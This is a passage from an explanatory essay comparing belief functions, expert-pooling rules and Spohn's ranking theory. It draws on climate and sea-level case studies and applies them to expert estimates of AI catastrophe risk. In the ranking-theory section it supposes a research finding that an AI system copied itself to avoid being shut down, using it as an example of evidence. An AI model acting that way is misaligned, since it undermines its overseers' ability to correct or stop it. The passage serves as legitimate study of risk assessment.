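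Fioretti (2023), in *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice*, develops the open-world reading furthest. Mass on the whole frame represents suspended judgment about the listed outcomes, and mass on the empty set represents the fear that something nobody has imagined may happen. Fioretti measures that fear by the amount of conflict in the evidence, arguing that contradictions make people doubt their picture of how the world works. When two doctors give opposite diagnoses, Fioretti concludes that the patient might have something else. For the experts on loss of control and misuse, the same reasoning would put a mass of 0.99 on an unlisted outcome.

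That is hard to accept, because two experts who disagree about which of two things will happen have given no evidence for a third. *Reasoning with Mass Distributions* (2013) makes a similar objection to Smets, treating the mass on the empty set as a sign that the experts were inconsistent. This mass can appear even when experts agree. If ten experts all report [0.15, 0.85, 0], Smets's rule puts 0.80 on the empty set, an effect that *A belief combination rule for a large number of sources* (2018) calls "auto-conflict". On the other hand, experts who have all overlooked the same danger may produce no conflict.

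Mass on the empty set also stays there, because the empty set has no overlap with any later claim. In an example from Smarandache and Dezert, three sources put all the mass on the empty set, so no fourth source can change the result.

Conflict is more useful as a prompt to think again than as a measure of unknown dangers. Smets wanted a high conflict value to make people re-examine their evidence, and Fioretti suggests that people start looking for new hypotheses once conflict passes some threshold. The two AI experts might notice that a criminal could deliberately release an AI system that then escapes everyone's control. If the frame includes such mixed catastrophes, "loss of control" and "misuse" no longer exclude each other, and most of the conflict disappears.

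The simplest way to put a number on an unforeseen kind of catastrophe is to add an extra outcome to the list, a method that Martin and colleagues mention. Suppose the frame contains loss of control, misuse, another kind of catastrophe, and no catastrophe. If each expert's remaining 0.1 goes to the set of all outcomes except the kind that expert favors, Dempster's rule puts 0.05 on the pair {another kind, no catastrophe}. The unforeseen kind then has Belief 0 and Plausibility 0.05. If the analyst considers each expert only 50% reliable, its Plausibility rises to 0.38, as a measure of unknown dangers should when the experts are less reliable.

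Fioretti calls adding an extra outcome an "easy but illusory solution" that lets people ignore disturbing clues. This criticism is more justified against probability, which has to give "another kind" a definite number, than against belief functions, which can record that nothing supports that outcome and little rules it out.

### Is the variety of rules a defect?

Lohn considers the number of rules an important shortcoming, but some of the variety is unavoidable. Two experts with identical triplets may have read the same papers or have separate evidence. A rule that uses only the triplets gives the same answer in both cases, so it can't be right in both. Combining probabilities raises the same problem, as with the two experts who both said 20%.

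Probability also has rival methods for a single aim, such as pooling expert opinions. Suppose one expert puts 0.4 on loss of control, 0.1 on misuse and 0.5 on no catastrophe, and another swaps the first two figures. Both think a catastrophe is 50% likely. Averaging also gives 50%, but logarithmic pooling gives 44% if the analyst pools the two kinds of catastrophe separately and adds the results. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula can both avoid this inconsistency and be externally Bayesian. It also cites the reply, from Dennis Lindley and others, that a pooled distribution is nobody's belief and so needn't behave like one. That reply is less convincing if a minister intends to adopt the pooled figure as their own belief.

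It is harder to choose between rules meant for the same situation. Dempster's rule, Yager's rule and PCR5 all combine independent experts, but they give Plausibilities of 0.0003, 0.251 and 0.05 for the concerned group and the skeptics. Dempster's rule requires both groups to be fully reliable, which nobody believes. Yager's rule leaves the conflict between them unresolved. An analyst can defend either rule by stating its assumption before seeing the results. PCR5 is harder to defend this way, even though its result looks moderate. If the doubt is about how reliable the experts are, discounting them and keeping Dempster's rule lets readers see the assumption in the inputs.

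A survey with many experts may need more than one rule, because some experts share evidence and others hold incompatible theories. *A hierarchical fusion of expert opinion in the TBM*, which uses Smets's version of the theory, applies the cautious rule within schools of thought and the disjunctive rule between them.

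## What happened when climate experts' judgments were turned into belief functions?

Minh Ha-Duong, a climate researcher in France, devised a way of combining experts' judgments by school of thought and tried it on a disagreement about climate sensitivity. This is how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled from its preindustrial level. Since 1979 scientists had usually put it between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. One could argue that a doubling would not be immediately dangerous at the lower figure, but it certainly would be at the higher one.

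### Sixteen climate scientists

For a study published in 1995, Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 leading US climate scientists and asked each for a probability distribution for climate sensitivity. Fourteen gave more than half of their probability to the usual range. One was certain that climate sensitivity was below 1.5°C, and three thought that a doubling of CO2 might cool the planet. The experts' opinions were not independent, because they shared data and models, and nobody had a measure of how reliable each expert was.

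Ha-Duong (2008), in *Hierarchical fusion of expert opinions in the Transferable Belief Model*, divided the possible values into seven intervals and entered each expert's opinion in two ways. The first kept the probabilities as they were, with no ignorance. The second assumed that the experts had given pignistic probabilities, which split any ignorance equally, and looked for the belief function with the most ignorance that would produce the same figures. To find it, rank the intervals from most to least probable, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The set of the k most probable intervals then gets the mass

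$$m(A_k) = k\,(p_k - p_{k+1}).$$

One expert gave a probability of 0.40 to 2.5–3.5°C, 0.26 to 1.5–2.5°C, 0.20 to 3.5–4.5°C and 0.14 to 0–1.5°C. The conversion assigns a mass of 0.14 to 2.5–3.5°C, 0.12 to 1.5–3.5°C, 0.18 to 1.5–4.5°C and 0.56 to 0–4.5°C. The expert's probability for the usual range of 1.5–4.5°C was 0.86, but after the conversion its Belief is 0.44 and its Plausibility is 1. All of the extra ignorance comes from an assumption about how the expert arrived at the probabilities, and nobody had asked the expert about that.

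### What each rule produced

Ha-Duong compared four main methods. For Dempster's rule, Ha-Duong treated each expert as 80% reliable and called that figure arbitrary. Where the table shows a single number, Belief and Plausibility are equal after rounding.

| Input | Rule | Below 1.5°C | 1.5–4.5°C | Above 4.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Averaging | 0.23 to 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Probabilities | Dempster | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0 |
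| Probabilities | Disjunctive | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.86 |
| Probabilities | Schools of thought | 0.79 to 1 | 0 to 0.16 | 0 to 0.06 |
| With the most ignorance | Averaging | 0.07 to 0.69 | 0.27 to 0.93 | 0 to 0.45 |
| With the most ignorance | Dempster | 0.02 to 0.03 | 0.97 to 0.98 | 0 |
| With the most ignorance | Disjunctive | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| With the most ignorance | Schools of thought | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.61 |

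Ha-Duong considered the results from Dempster's rule far too precise for experts who share so much evidence. Applying the cautious rule to all 16 experts at once left at least 0.95 of the mass on the empty set, which shows only that they contradict one another. Averaging produced usable results, but it gives more weight to views that more experts hold, and Ha-Duong thought scientific theories should be judged on their merits, not by their number of supporters.

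The method based on schools of thought comes from the sociology of science. When scientists face a big unsolved problem, they often form camps around rival theories, and one theory eventually prevails. Ha-Duong therefore used the cautious rule within each school, whose members share evidence, and the disjunctive rule between schools, on the assumption that at least one school is right. The four schools consisted of three experts who allowed for cooling as well as very strong warming, four who allowed for very strong warming only, eight who ruled out both extremes, and the one who was certain of a value below 1.5°C.

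Under the disjunctive rule, the Belief in a claim is the product of the schools' Beliefs. A claim is implausible only if every school finds it so. The four schools gave a climate sensitivity above 4.5°C Plausibilities of 0.48, 0.26, 0 and 0, so the combined Plausibility is

$$1 - (1-0.48)(1-0.26) \approx 0.61.$$

This is the only informative figure in the last row of the table. Much of the vagueness comes from the lone expert, who gave the usual range a Belief of zero. The combined Belief in the range is therefore zero, even though the eight moderate experts together had a Belief of 0.81. Ha-Duong wanted to keep minority views from being outvoted, but the method lets one expert cancel the Belief of fifteen others.

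The lone expert has even more influence when the inputs are plain probabilities. Within the three larger schools, the experts' probabilities contradict one another so much that 86% or more of each school's mass goes to the empty set. The lone expert's school has no such internal conflict, and the combined Belief in a climate sensitivity below 1.5°C is 0.79. Ha-Duong called the method "useless, or at least highly unstable" for such inputs, and recommended it for experts who express their ignorance from the start.

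The result also depends on how the analyst groups the experts. When Ha-Duong merged the two schools that allowed for very strong warming, the Plausibility of a value above 4.5°C fell from 0.61 to 0.15. Ha-Duong had sorted the experts by the shapes of their probability distributions, as a stopgap. Better ways to group them would be to study who publishes with whom, analyze the interview transcripts, or ask the experts themselves.

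Later evidence supported the majority of the experts. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, concluded that climate sensitivity is very likely between 2°C and 5°C. The answer from Dempster's rule, which Ha-Duong had rejected as overconfident, now looks fairly accurate. But the rule would have given an equally confident answer if the experts' shared data had misled them all, so this one success is weak evidence that the rule is reliable.

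### From climate sensitivity to future warming

In *Climate Projections for the 21st Century Using Random Sets* (2003), Elmar Kriegler and Hermann Held of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research started from published estimates instead of interviews. They collected several probability distributions for climate sensitivity and drew the lower and upper curves that enclosed them all. They cut the area between the curves into horizontal slices and assigned each slice's probability, as a mass, to the interval between the curves at that height. If the studies' medians ran from 2°C to 4°C, for example, the mass from the slice around the median would go to the whole interval from 2°C to 4°C.

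They did the same for the cooling effect of airborne particles and used simple intervals for six other quantities, including the growth of emissions. They then multiplied the masses, treating the quantities as independent, and used a simple climate model to find the least and most warming each combination allowed.

The resulting probability bounds were almost uninformative. The probability that warming from 1860 to 2100 would fall within the IPCC's expected range of 1.8°C to 6.6°C could be anything from 0 to 1. The probability of less warming was between 0 and 0.95, and the probability of more was between 0 and 0.965. Kriegler and Held explained that they had included every major source of uncertainty and had not given better studies more weight. They had also treated climate sensitivity and the cooling effect of particles as unrelated, although researchers estimate both from the same temperature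 record, so a high value for one usually goes with a high value for the other.

The journal version, *Utilizing belief functions for the estimation of future climate change* (2005), and a doctoral thesis, Kriegler (2005), in *Imprecise Probability Analysis for Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, developed the approach. The thesis added the step of learning from data, by comparing a climate model with the temperature record of the 20th century. Ha-Duong lists the resulting bounds on climate sensitivity:

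| | Below 1.5°C | 1.5–4.5°C | 4.5–10°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article, from the literature | 0 to 0.08 | 0.12 to 1 | 0 to 0.80 |
| Thesis, from the literature | 0 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.98 | 0.02 to 0.62 |
| Thesis, after the temperature record | below 0.001 | 0.53 to 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.47 |

The last row uses Dempster's rule. Kriegler also tried updating every probability in the corresponding set by Bayes' rule, and got no meaningful bounds. This is belief inertia in a real application. The result favors belief functions only if there is reason to trust Dempster's rule. Kriegler blamed the failure mainly on starting from a belief function, and concluded that doing so is sensible only when a stricter way of updating is available.

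The thesis still supported conclusions relevant to policymakers. Without new climate policies, warming was very unlikely to stay below 2°C in the 21st century. For the lower bound on the probability of staying below 2°C to be more than negligible, governments would have to stabilize greenhouse gases at the equivalent of about 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide.

### Sea walls at Le Havre

Belief functions did better on a narrower question, how high a flood coastal defenses should withstand at the end of the century. Engineers usually design for the centennial sea level, which the sea has a 1% chance of exceeding in any year. They estimate it from past measurements, which don't account for climate change. In *Combining statistical and expert evidence using belief functions*, Ben Abdallah, Mouhous-Voyneau and Denœux (2014) combined these measurements with experts' projections of sea-level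 rise.

In *Combining statistical and subjective evidence*, Denœux (2012) works through an early version for the French port of Le Havre, using 15 years of measurements. The centennial sea level that best fits the data gets a Plausibility of 1, and a level that makes the data half as likely as the best fit does gets 0.5. The two expert assessments of sea-level rise were an IPCC range of 0.18 to 0.79 meters and oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf's range of 0.5 to 1.4 meters. Studies of the physical limits had also found that a rise of more than 2 meters by 2100 was impossible.

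A computer then draws two random numbers between 0 and 1. The first selects the interval of centennial levels whose plausibility is at least that number, and the second does the same for sea-level rise. Adding the two intervals gives a range for the future centennial level. After many draws, the Belief that the level will exceed 10 meters, for example, is the share of ranges that lie entirely above 10 meters, and the Plausibility is the share that lie at least partly above it.

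Ben Abdallah and colleagues found that most of the uncertainty about the centennial level at the end of the century comes from sea-level rise rather than the flood statistics. Engineers can therefore expect better projections of the rise to help more than a longer record of past floods. Ben Abdallah's thesis from the same year, *Modelling sea-level rise uncertainties for coastal defence adaptation using belief functions* (2014), also uses the method to estimate how much a typical coastal defense would need reinforcing.

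The problem suits belief functions unusually well. The statistics and the experts' judgments describe different quantities, which the engineer adds together, so the two sources can't contradict each other. Anyone who doubts the experts' judgments can replace them and keep the rest.

### Cooke's case for testing the experts

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who has studied expert judgment for decades, thinks climate scientists should not adopt alternatives to probability that computer scientists have already tried and dropped. In *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, Cooke (2014) counted terms for methods of handling uncertainty in the proceedings of a leading conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence. In 1985 "belief function" was the most common term, and "Bayes" made up 26% of the total. The share of "Bayes" rose to 79% by 2000 and 97% by 2012. These counts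 reflect what researchers at one conference preferred to work on, so they are only indirect evidence about which method is best.

Cooke's main argument is that if nobody can tell experts' good probability ranges from bad ones, every way of combining them is equally justified. Ha-Duong's very different results from the same 16 experts illustrate the problem.

Cooke's remedy is to test the experts on questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each question, the expert gives a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The analyst then gives more weight to experts whose ranges are both accurate and narrow. In a study of information security, the best of 13 experts gave ranges that contained nine of ten true values, while the worst expert's ranges contained only one.

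The weights given to experts can change the conclusion a great deal. Twelve experts estimated how much the Greenland ice sheet will have added to sea levels by 2100. Each gave a figure they were 95% sure the rise would not exceed, and these ranged from 15 to 120 centimeters. Weighting the experts equally gave a combined figure of about 80 centimeters, while weighting them by performance gave one close to 30.

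Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 45 of 62 studies when researchers scored both methods on test questions that had not been used to set the weights. Some earlier checks, including one of 40 studies, found no significant difference. Weighting experts by how often other scientists cite them did no better than weighting them equally.

Testing experts is compatible with belief functions, since their scores could supply the reliability figures that discounting needs and that Ha-Duong lacked. But if testing shows an analyst which experts to trust, it weakens one reason for using belief functions, which is that they are designed for cases where the analyst doesn't know.

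A more basic objection is that nobody should combine the experts' judgments at all. Morgan and Keith, who collected the 16 judgments, argued that a single combined distribution often oversimplifies and decision-makers should see the individual opinions. Cooke answers that decision-makers who see figures from 15 to 120 centimeters still don't know how high to build.

### What the IPCC uses instead

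The IPCC did not adopt belief functions. It uses fixed terms for probability, such as "likely" for at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. Since 2010 its guidance has also included a separate scale of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Together, the two scales give readers part of what Lohn wants from Belief and Plausibility, because they show both how probable a finding is and how well supported it is.

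However, words are hard to calculate with. Cooke takes six conclusions about climate change from a 2010 report by the US National Research Council, which used an earlier version of the IPCC's scale. If each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true could be anything from 0 to 80%, and the report gives no way to narrow that range.

The IPCC came closer to belief functions in its 2021 report, which drew bounds around several competing probability distributions for sea-level rise, much as Kriegler and Held had done for climate sensitivity. Other researchers have since tried to produce a single distribution again. *Fusion of Probabilistic Projections of Sea-Level Rise* merges the report's ice-sheet models and expert judgments, and gives a very likely range of 0.3 to 1.0 meters for the rise by 2100 if emissions are low.

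### Would schools of thought work for AI?

An analyst could easily treat the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration as schools of thought, but even before the groups were combined, Ha-Duong's conversion would assign a Belief of zero in catastrophe to everyone who thinks it less likely than not, whatever their evidence. With two outcomes, the conversion turns a probability p below one half into the triplet [0, 1 − 2p, 2p]. The concerned group's initial median of 25% becomes [0, 0.5, 0.5], and the skeptics' 0.1% becomes [0, 0.998, 0.002].

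The Plausibility then depends almost entirely on the grouping:

| Experts and grouping | Plausibility of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Two medians, as two schools | 0.50 |
| Two medians, as one school | 0.002 |
| All 22 participants, in two schools | 0.08 |
| Two medians and Roman Yampolskiy (99%), as three schools | 1 |

The third row differs from the first because the cautious rule keeps only the strongest argument on each side. The least worried member of the concerned group said 4%, which converts to [0, 0.92, 0.08], and that person's argument against catastrophe determines the whole group's Plausibility. In the last row, adding one very pessimistic expert produces total ignorance, [0, 0, 1], just as the lone climate scientist removed all Belief in the usual range.

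Asking experts for triplets directly would avoid the conversion, but the result would still depend on how the experts were grouped. If one school gave [0.1, 0.3, 0.6] and the other [0.01, 0.9, 0.09], the disjunctive rule would produce a Belief in catastrophe of 0.001, lower than either school's, and a Plausibility of 0.73.

Experts would also need to be grouped into schools on a better basis than their answers. The institute recruited its two groups because their forecasts differed, so using them as schools assumes that the forecasts reflect rival theories. In Field's survey, one cluster of experts saw AI as a tool and the other saw it as an agent. These views are closer to theories, and future AI systems could in principle show which is right. An analyst who used these clusters as schools should still report the result for other groupings, as Ha-Duong did.

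A century of temperature measurements allowed Kriegler to rule out a climate sensitivity below 1.5°C almost completely, though the Plausibility of a value above 4.5°C fell only from 0.62 to 0.47. There is no comparable record for AI that could rule out either school's view of catastrophe. So far, Cooke's tests would not separate the schools either, because participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions did not correlate significantly with their views of the long-term risk.

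For AI risks that already have historical data, the sea-wall study is the easiest to copy. Analysts could, for example, combine statistics on cyberattacks with experts' judgments of how much AI will increase the damage. As at Le Havre, the result would show whether better statistics or better forecasts would reduce the uncertainty more.

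## Can ranking theory represent these judgments instead?

Someone can be fairly sure that AI won't cause a catastrophe without having a probability, or a Belief and a Plausibility, in mind. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced ranking theory in 1988 to describe such opinions. It records which claims a person believes or disbelieves, and uses whole numbers to represent how firmly.

### Grades of disbelief

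A rank is a grade of disbelief. Rank 0 means that a person doesn't disbelieve a claim, rank 1 means that they disbelieve it slightly, and higher ranks mean firmer disbelief. Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, in *Ranking Theory*, give rank 0 to the claim that one of the possible outcomes will happen and an infinite rank to a contradiction. The central rule is the law of disjunction:

$$\kappa(A \text{ or } B) = \min\{\kappa(A), \kappa(B)\}.$$

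For example, a person who disbelieves loss of control to rank 3 and misuse to rank 2 disbelieves "loss of control or misuse" to rank 2.

The law of negation follows. Either a claim or its negation must be true, so at least one of them has rank 0, and nobody can disbelieve both. If catastrophe has rank 2, "no catastrophe" has rank 0, and the person believes with firmness 2 that there will be no catastrophe. If both have rank 0, the person suspends judgment. A two-sided rank puts all this on one scale:

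$$\tau(A) = \kappa(\text{not } A) - \kappa(A).$$

It is positive for belief, negative for disbelief and zero for suspended judgment. In this example catastrophe has a two-sided rank of −2.

If people believe whatever they consider probable enough, they can believe each of several claims without believing that all of them are true. Suppose a policymaker believes anything with a probability of at least 95%, and considers 20 independent routes to catastrophe with a probability of 2% each. The policymaker believes of each route that it won't happen, but doesn't believe that none of them will, because the probability of that is only 67%. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox, after a lottery in which each ticket will almost certainly lose but one must win.

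Spohn wants a person's beliefs to be consistent and to include everything that follows from them, and ranks guarantee both. Someone who disbelieves each of the 20 routes also disbelieves that any of them will happen. This holds even under a stricter standard that counts only ranks above, say, 3 as disbelief.

The drawback is that the number of routes to catastrophe doesn't affect its rank. If every route has rank 2, catastrophe has rank 2, whether there are 20 routes or a thousand. Someone who worries about AI partly because many different things could go wrong can't express that worry by adding routes of equal rank.

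### Three findings that change a person's mind

Ranks change with evidence through conditional ranks, which measure how firmly someone would disbelieve B if A were true:

$$\kappa(B \mid A) = \kappa(A \text{ and } B) - \kappa(A).$$

Suppose a person disbelieves to rank 2 that there will be a catastrophe. Researchers then report that an AI system copied itself to avoid being shut down. Before the report, the person disbelieved to rank 1 that anyone would find this, given no catastrophe, but did not disbelieve it at all given a catastrophe.

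"Catastrophe and this finding" has rank 2 + 0 = 2, and "no catastrophe and this finding" has rank 0 + 1 = 1. The finding is now a fact, so we subtract the lower number, 1, from both. Catastrophe drops to rank 1 and "no catastrophe" is back at 0. Two more findings of the same strength, independent of the first whether or not a catastrophe is coming, have the following effect:

| | Rank of catastrophe | Rank of no catastrophe | The person's opinion |
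|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 0 | There will be no catastrophe (firmness 2) |
| After one finding | 1 | 0 | There will be no catastrophe (firmness 1) |
| After two | 0 | 0 | Suspended judgment |
| After three | 0 | 1 | There will be a catastrophe (firmness 1) |

People are rarely certain of what they read, so Kern-Isberner and colleagues also let a person accept a finding with limited firmness. This changes only the rank of the finding and leaves the conditional ranks the same. In this example, accepting each finding with firmness 1 has the same effect as being certain of it, provided the absence of the finding would not be surprising if a catastrophe were coming. With probabilities, any doubt about a finding would weaken its effect.

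Spohn invented ranks mainly to describe a series of changes like this. Earlier theories of belief change only ordered a person's beliefs from most to least firm, which was enough for one change of mind but not for several. In an example from Kern-Isberner and colleagues, someone learns that Tweetie is a bird and comes to believe that Tweetie can fly, then learns that Tweetie is a penguin and comes to believe the opposite. One set of starting ranks produces both changes.

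### Are ranks just rounded probabilities?

Ranking theory resembles probability theory, except that it takes the minimum where probability theory adds, and adds where probability theory multiplies. Orders of magnitude of probabilities follow nearly the same rules, so many researchers read a rank as an order of magnitude. Giang and Shenoy (2013), in *A Qualitative Linear Utility Theory for Spohn's Theory of Epistemic Beliefs*, illustrate this with powers of ten. Probabilities from 10% to 100% have rank 0, those from 1% to just under 10% have rank 1, and those from 0.1% to just under 1% have rank 2. On this reading, each of the three findings would be like evidence that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten, taking them from 1:100 to 1:10, then 1:1, then 10:1.

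This seems to work well for the two groups in the adversarial collaboration. The concerned group's initial median of 25% has rank 0, which means suspended judgment, and the skeptics' 0.1% has rank 2. But the result depends on using base ten. In base two, 25% has rank 1, so the concerned group would also count as believing that there will be no catastrophe. The base sets the probability below which a person disbelieves something, which is 10% for base ten and 50% for base two. This threshold brings back the lottery paradox. The policymaker's 20 routes each have rank 1 in base ten, but the probability that at least one happens is 33%, which has rank 0 instead of the rank 1 that the law of disjunction requires.

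Rounding can also reverse the order of two claims. *On Transformations between Probability and Spohnian Disbelief Functions* (Giang and Shenoy 2013) gives an example with base five in which one outcome has a probability of 23% and rank 0, while two others have probabilities of 15% and 10% and both have rank 1. The claim that one of those two will occur is slightly more probable than the first outcome, at 25%, but it is also more disbelieved, at rank 1.

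Their solution is to go through the outcomes from most to least probable and raise the rank only after an outcome that is more probable than all the remaining ones together. This never reverses the order, but it can't distinguish our two groups. With only two outcomes of unequal probability, the less probable one always gets rank 1, whether its probability is 25% or 0.1%.

Spohn considers this probabilistic reading of ranks misleading. It is exact only if each rank is infinitely less probable than the one before. Believing something would then mean being practically certain of it, but people believe many things they would not bet their lives on. In *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory*, Spohn (2017) admits to not knowing how ranks and probabilities are related and recommends developing the two theories separately. That may be good advice for philosophers, but it leaves a policymaker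 with no way to compare one adviser's rank of 2 with another's probability of 5%.

### Potential surprise and nested masses

One kind of belief function resembles ranks more closely. In 1949 the economist George Shackle proposed describing uncertainty by potential surprise, which is how surprised a person would be if something happened, on a scale that can run from 0 to 1. Like ranks, potential surprise obeys the law of disjunction. Spohn points out that Shafer's 1976 book connected it to belief functions. The potential surprise of a claim equals the Belief in its negation if the masses are consonant, meaning that the sets holding mass are nested.

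Suppose the evidence puts 0.5 on {no catastrophe}, 0.3 on {no catastrophe, misuse} and 0.2 on the whole frame, which also includes loss of control. The potential surprise is 0.5 for misuse and 0.8 for loss of control. For "misuse or loss of control" it is 0.5, the lower of the two.

Shafer described consonant evidence as "pointing in a single direction". A triplet is consonant only if its mass on catastrophe or its mass on no catastrophe is zero. The triplet [0, 0.9, 0.1] meets this condition and [0.1, 0.3, 0.6] does not, so potential surprise cannot exactly represent the judgment of an expert with some evidence on each side. Ha-Duong's conversion of the climate scientists' probabilities also produced nested sets, which is why it assigned zero Belief in catastrophe for any scientist who thought catastrophe less likely than not.

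Spohn argues that ranking theory is not just a special case of belief functions on a logarithmic scale, because the two theories update differently on new evidence. For example, the triplet [0, 0.99, 0.01] gives catastrophe a Plausibility of 0.01, which corresponds to rank 2 in base ten. On the same scale, the first finding about AI is the triplet [0.9, 0, 0.1]. Given this finding, ranking theory moves catastrophe to rank 1, which corresponds to [0, 0.9, 0.1]. Dempster's rule gives about [0.08, 0.91, 0.01], which matches no set of ranks because it puts mass on both catastrophe and no catastrophe.

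Shackle never found a satisfactory rule for how surprising it is for two things to happen together, or for how surprise should change with new information. Spohn regards conditional ranks, which settle both questions, as the main advance over Shackle.

### What rank 0 hides

After the second finding, both outcomes had rank 0. Three people in quite different situations would have those ranks. The table compares them with the corresponding belief functions:

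| Situation | Ranks of the two outcomes | Triplet |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence at all | 0 and 0 | [0, 0, 1] |
| A coin known to be fair | 0 and 0 | [0.5, 0.5, 0] |
| Strong evidence on both sides (after two findings) | 0 and 0 | [0.4975, 0.4975, 0.005] |

So ranks can't separate ignorance from a known even chance, which was the main complaint against single probabilities. In one way ranks do worse than single probabilities, because on the base-ten reading, catastrophe and its absence also both get rank zero for any probability of catastrophe from 10% to 90%.

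A defender could reply, as Bayesians do, that the difference appears in how people respond to new evidence. This reply is harder to make for ranks, because they handle statistical evidence poorly. If a coin is fair, heads has rank 0 on every toss. The ranks of independent events add up, so a thousand heads in a row also has rank 0, and no run of heads counts against the coin being fair. An analyst can give long runs a higher rank, but then the tosses no longer count as independent.

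Ranks are better suited to recording how firmly someone rejects a possibility. If one skeptic would take catastrophe seriously after a single strong finding and another only after three, they assign it different ranks, and both could state those ranks without naming a probability.

### Are ranks less accurate?

Like belief functions, ranks face an argument from accuracy. Raidl and Spohn (2020), in *An Accuracy Argument in Favor of Ranking Theory*, explain a version by the philosophers Branden Fitelson and David McCarthy that scores judgments about which claims are more credible, rather than numerical degrees of belief. If exactly one of two claims is true, someone who considers them equally credible gets a penalty of 1, and someone who considers the false one more credible gets a penalty of 2.

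Suppose a person disbelieves loss of control and misuse to rank 1 each. The law of disjunction makes "loss of control" and "loss of control or misuse" equally credible to them, so they receive a penalty if misuse happens. They could have avoided it at no risk by considering the broader claim more credible, since that claim can't be false when the narrower one is true. Probabilities avoid this problem if every outcome has a nonzero probability. Fitelson and McCarthy also show that if no other ordering of claims beats a given ordering in this way, some belief function produces that ordering.

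Raidl and Spohn answer with a measure that both rewards correct comparisons and punishes wrong ones, in a particular order of priority. Only orderings that come from ranks pass under this measure. They admit they designed it for ranking theory, but they argue that Fitelson and McCarthy similarly favored probability by choosing penalties under which a person guided by probabilities would do well. They conclude that accuracy alone can't decide between the theories.

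The example is still awkward for ranking theory, because a person who thinks misuse is possible seems to have reason to find the broader claim more plausible than the narrower one. Spohn can reply that a rank measures how firmly someone disbelieves a claim, not how likely it is. A policymaker who wants to know how likely a catastrophe is would then need something other than a rank.

### Combining several people's ranks

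To combine different people's ranks, an analyst has to assume that one person's rank of 2 is as firm as another's. In principle, we can measure a person's ranks by asking what they would still believe after giving up one belief and then another. But Spohn notes that the answers fix the ranks only up to a choice of unit, so ranks of 1 and 2 describe the same opinion as ranks of 2 and 4. Economists have a similar problem when comparing how much different people value things.

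In *On the semantics of merging*, Meyer sets this problem aside and compares several methods. One adds up everyone's ranks for each outcome, and another takes the highest. A third doubles the lowest rank given to an outcome and adds 1 if people ranked it differently. These methods often leave no outcome at rank 0, in which case Meyer subtracts the lowest resulting rank from every outcome's rank.

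Take a skeptic who disbelieves catastrophe to rank 2 and pessimists who each disbelieve "no catastrophe" to rank 1:

| Method | One skeptic and one pessimist | One skeptic and three pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | Catastrophe disbelieved to rank 1 | Catastrophe believed with firmness 1 |
| Highest rank | Catastrophe disbelieved to rank 1 | Catastrophe disbelieved to rank 1 |
| Based on the lowest rank | Suspended judgment | Suspended judgment |

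Choosing between adding ranks and the other two methods is much like choosing between Dempster's rule and the cautious rule, because adding counts each additional pessimist, while the other two methods ignore repeated opinions. Meyer also describes a method for people of unequal reliability, which follows the most reliable person and uses the others only to break ties.

Adding ranks also counts a shared starting point twice, as Dempster's rule does. If two experts both began disbelieving catastrophe to rank 2, and each moved to rank 1 after a different finding, adding their ranks gives 2. The analyst has to subtract the shared starting rank of 2 once to get the right answer, 0.

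The number that Meyer subtracts at the end measures how strongly the experts' opinions conflict, much as K does. If one expert disbelieves catastrophe to rank 10 and another disbelieves its absence to rank 10, adding their ranks gives 10 for both outcomes, and subtracting 10 leaves both at 0. Two experts who know nothing would produce the same combined opinion. An analyst can distinguish these cases by also reporting the subtracted number.

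Some theorists think that when two people contradict each other, their combined opinion should never agree with just one of them. Meyer rejects this condition because one person may find the other's view so implausible that the group should drop it. For this reason, adding the ranks in the first column of the table gives a combined opinion that agrees with the skeptic. That is sensible only if the skeptic really holds their opinion more firmly than the other person does, and isn't just using a smaller unit.

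### Paying for a safeguard

Ranks can guide decisions too. In work first published in 2000, Giang and Shenoy adapted the standard theory of expected utility, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. They begin by comparing every outcome with a gamble between the best outcome and the worst. An outcome's utility is a pair of numbers: the ranks of the best and the worst outcome in the gamble that the person considers equally good. If an option leads to outcomes oᵢ with ranks δᵢ, its utility is

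$$U = \min_i\{\delta_i + U(o_i)\},$$

where the minimum applies to each number in the pair separately. To compare options, subtract the first number from the second. The higher result is better.

Suppose a costly safeguard would certainly prevent a catastrophe. The best outcome is to avoid both the cost and the catastrophe, and the worst is the catastrophe. If a policymaker disbelieves catastrophe to rank 2, going without the safeguard has the utility (0, 2), or 2 for short. To value the safeguard, the policymaker asks how firmly they would have to disbelieve catastrophe for going without to be just as good as paying. If the answer is rank 3, the safeguard has a utility of 3, which is higher than 2, so it is worth buying. Under ranking theory, it can therefore be worth paying to prevent something that the policymaker believes won't happen.

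If the safeguard is more expensive, the answer might be only 1. The policymaker should then refuse it at first, be indifferent after one of the three findings about AI, and buy it after a second.

The theory does less well with safeguards that only reduce the risk. Suppose that with the safeguard the policymaker would disbelieve catastrophe to rank k, and that paying for it without a catastrophe has a utility of x. If a catastrophe is equally bad with or without the expense, the safeguard's utility is the smaller of x and k. This has two odd consequences:

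- If there are 20 routes to catastrophe at rank 2 and a safeguard closes 19 of them, catastrophe stays at rank 2. The safeguard is never better than doing nothing, however cheap it is. If the routes were equally probable and each unlikely, it would remove about 95% of the risk.
- If a safeguard raises catastrophe to rank 3, it has the same utility whether x is 3 or 10. A much cheaper safeguard with the same effect comes out no better.

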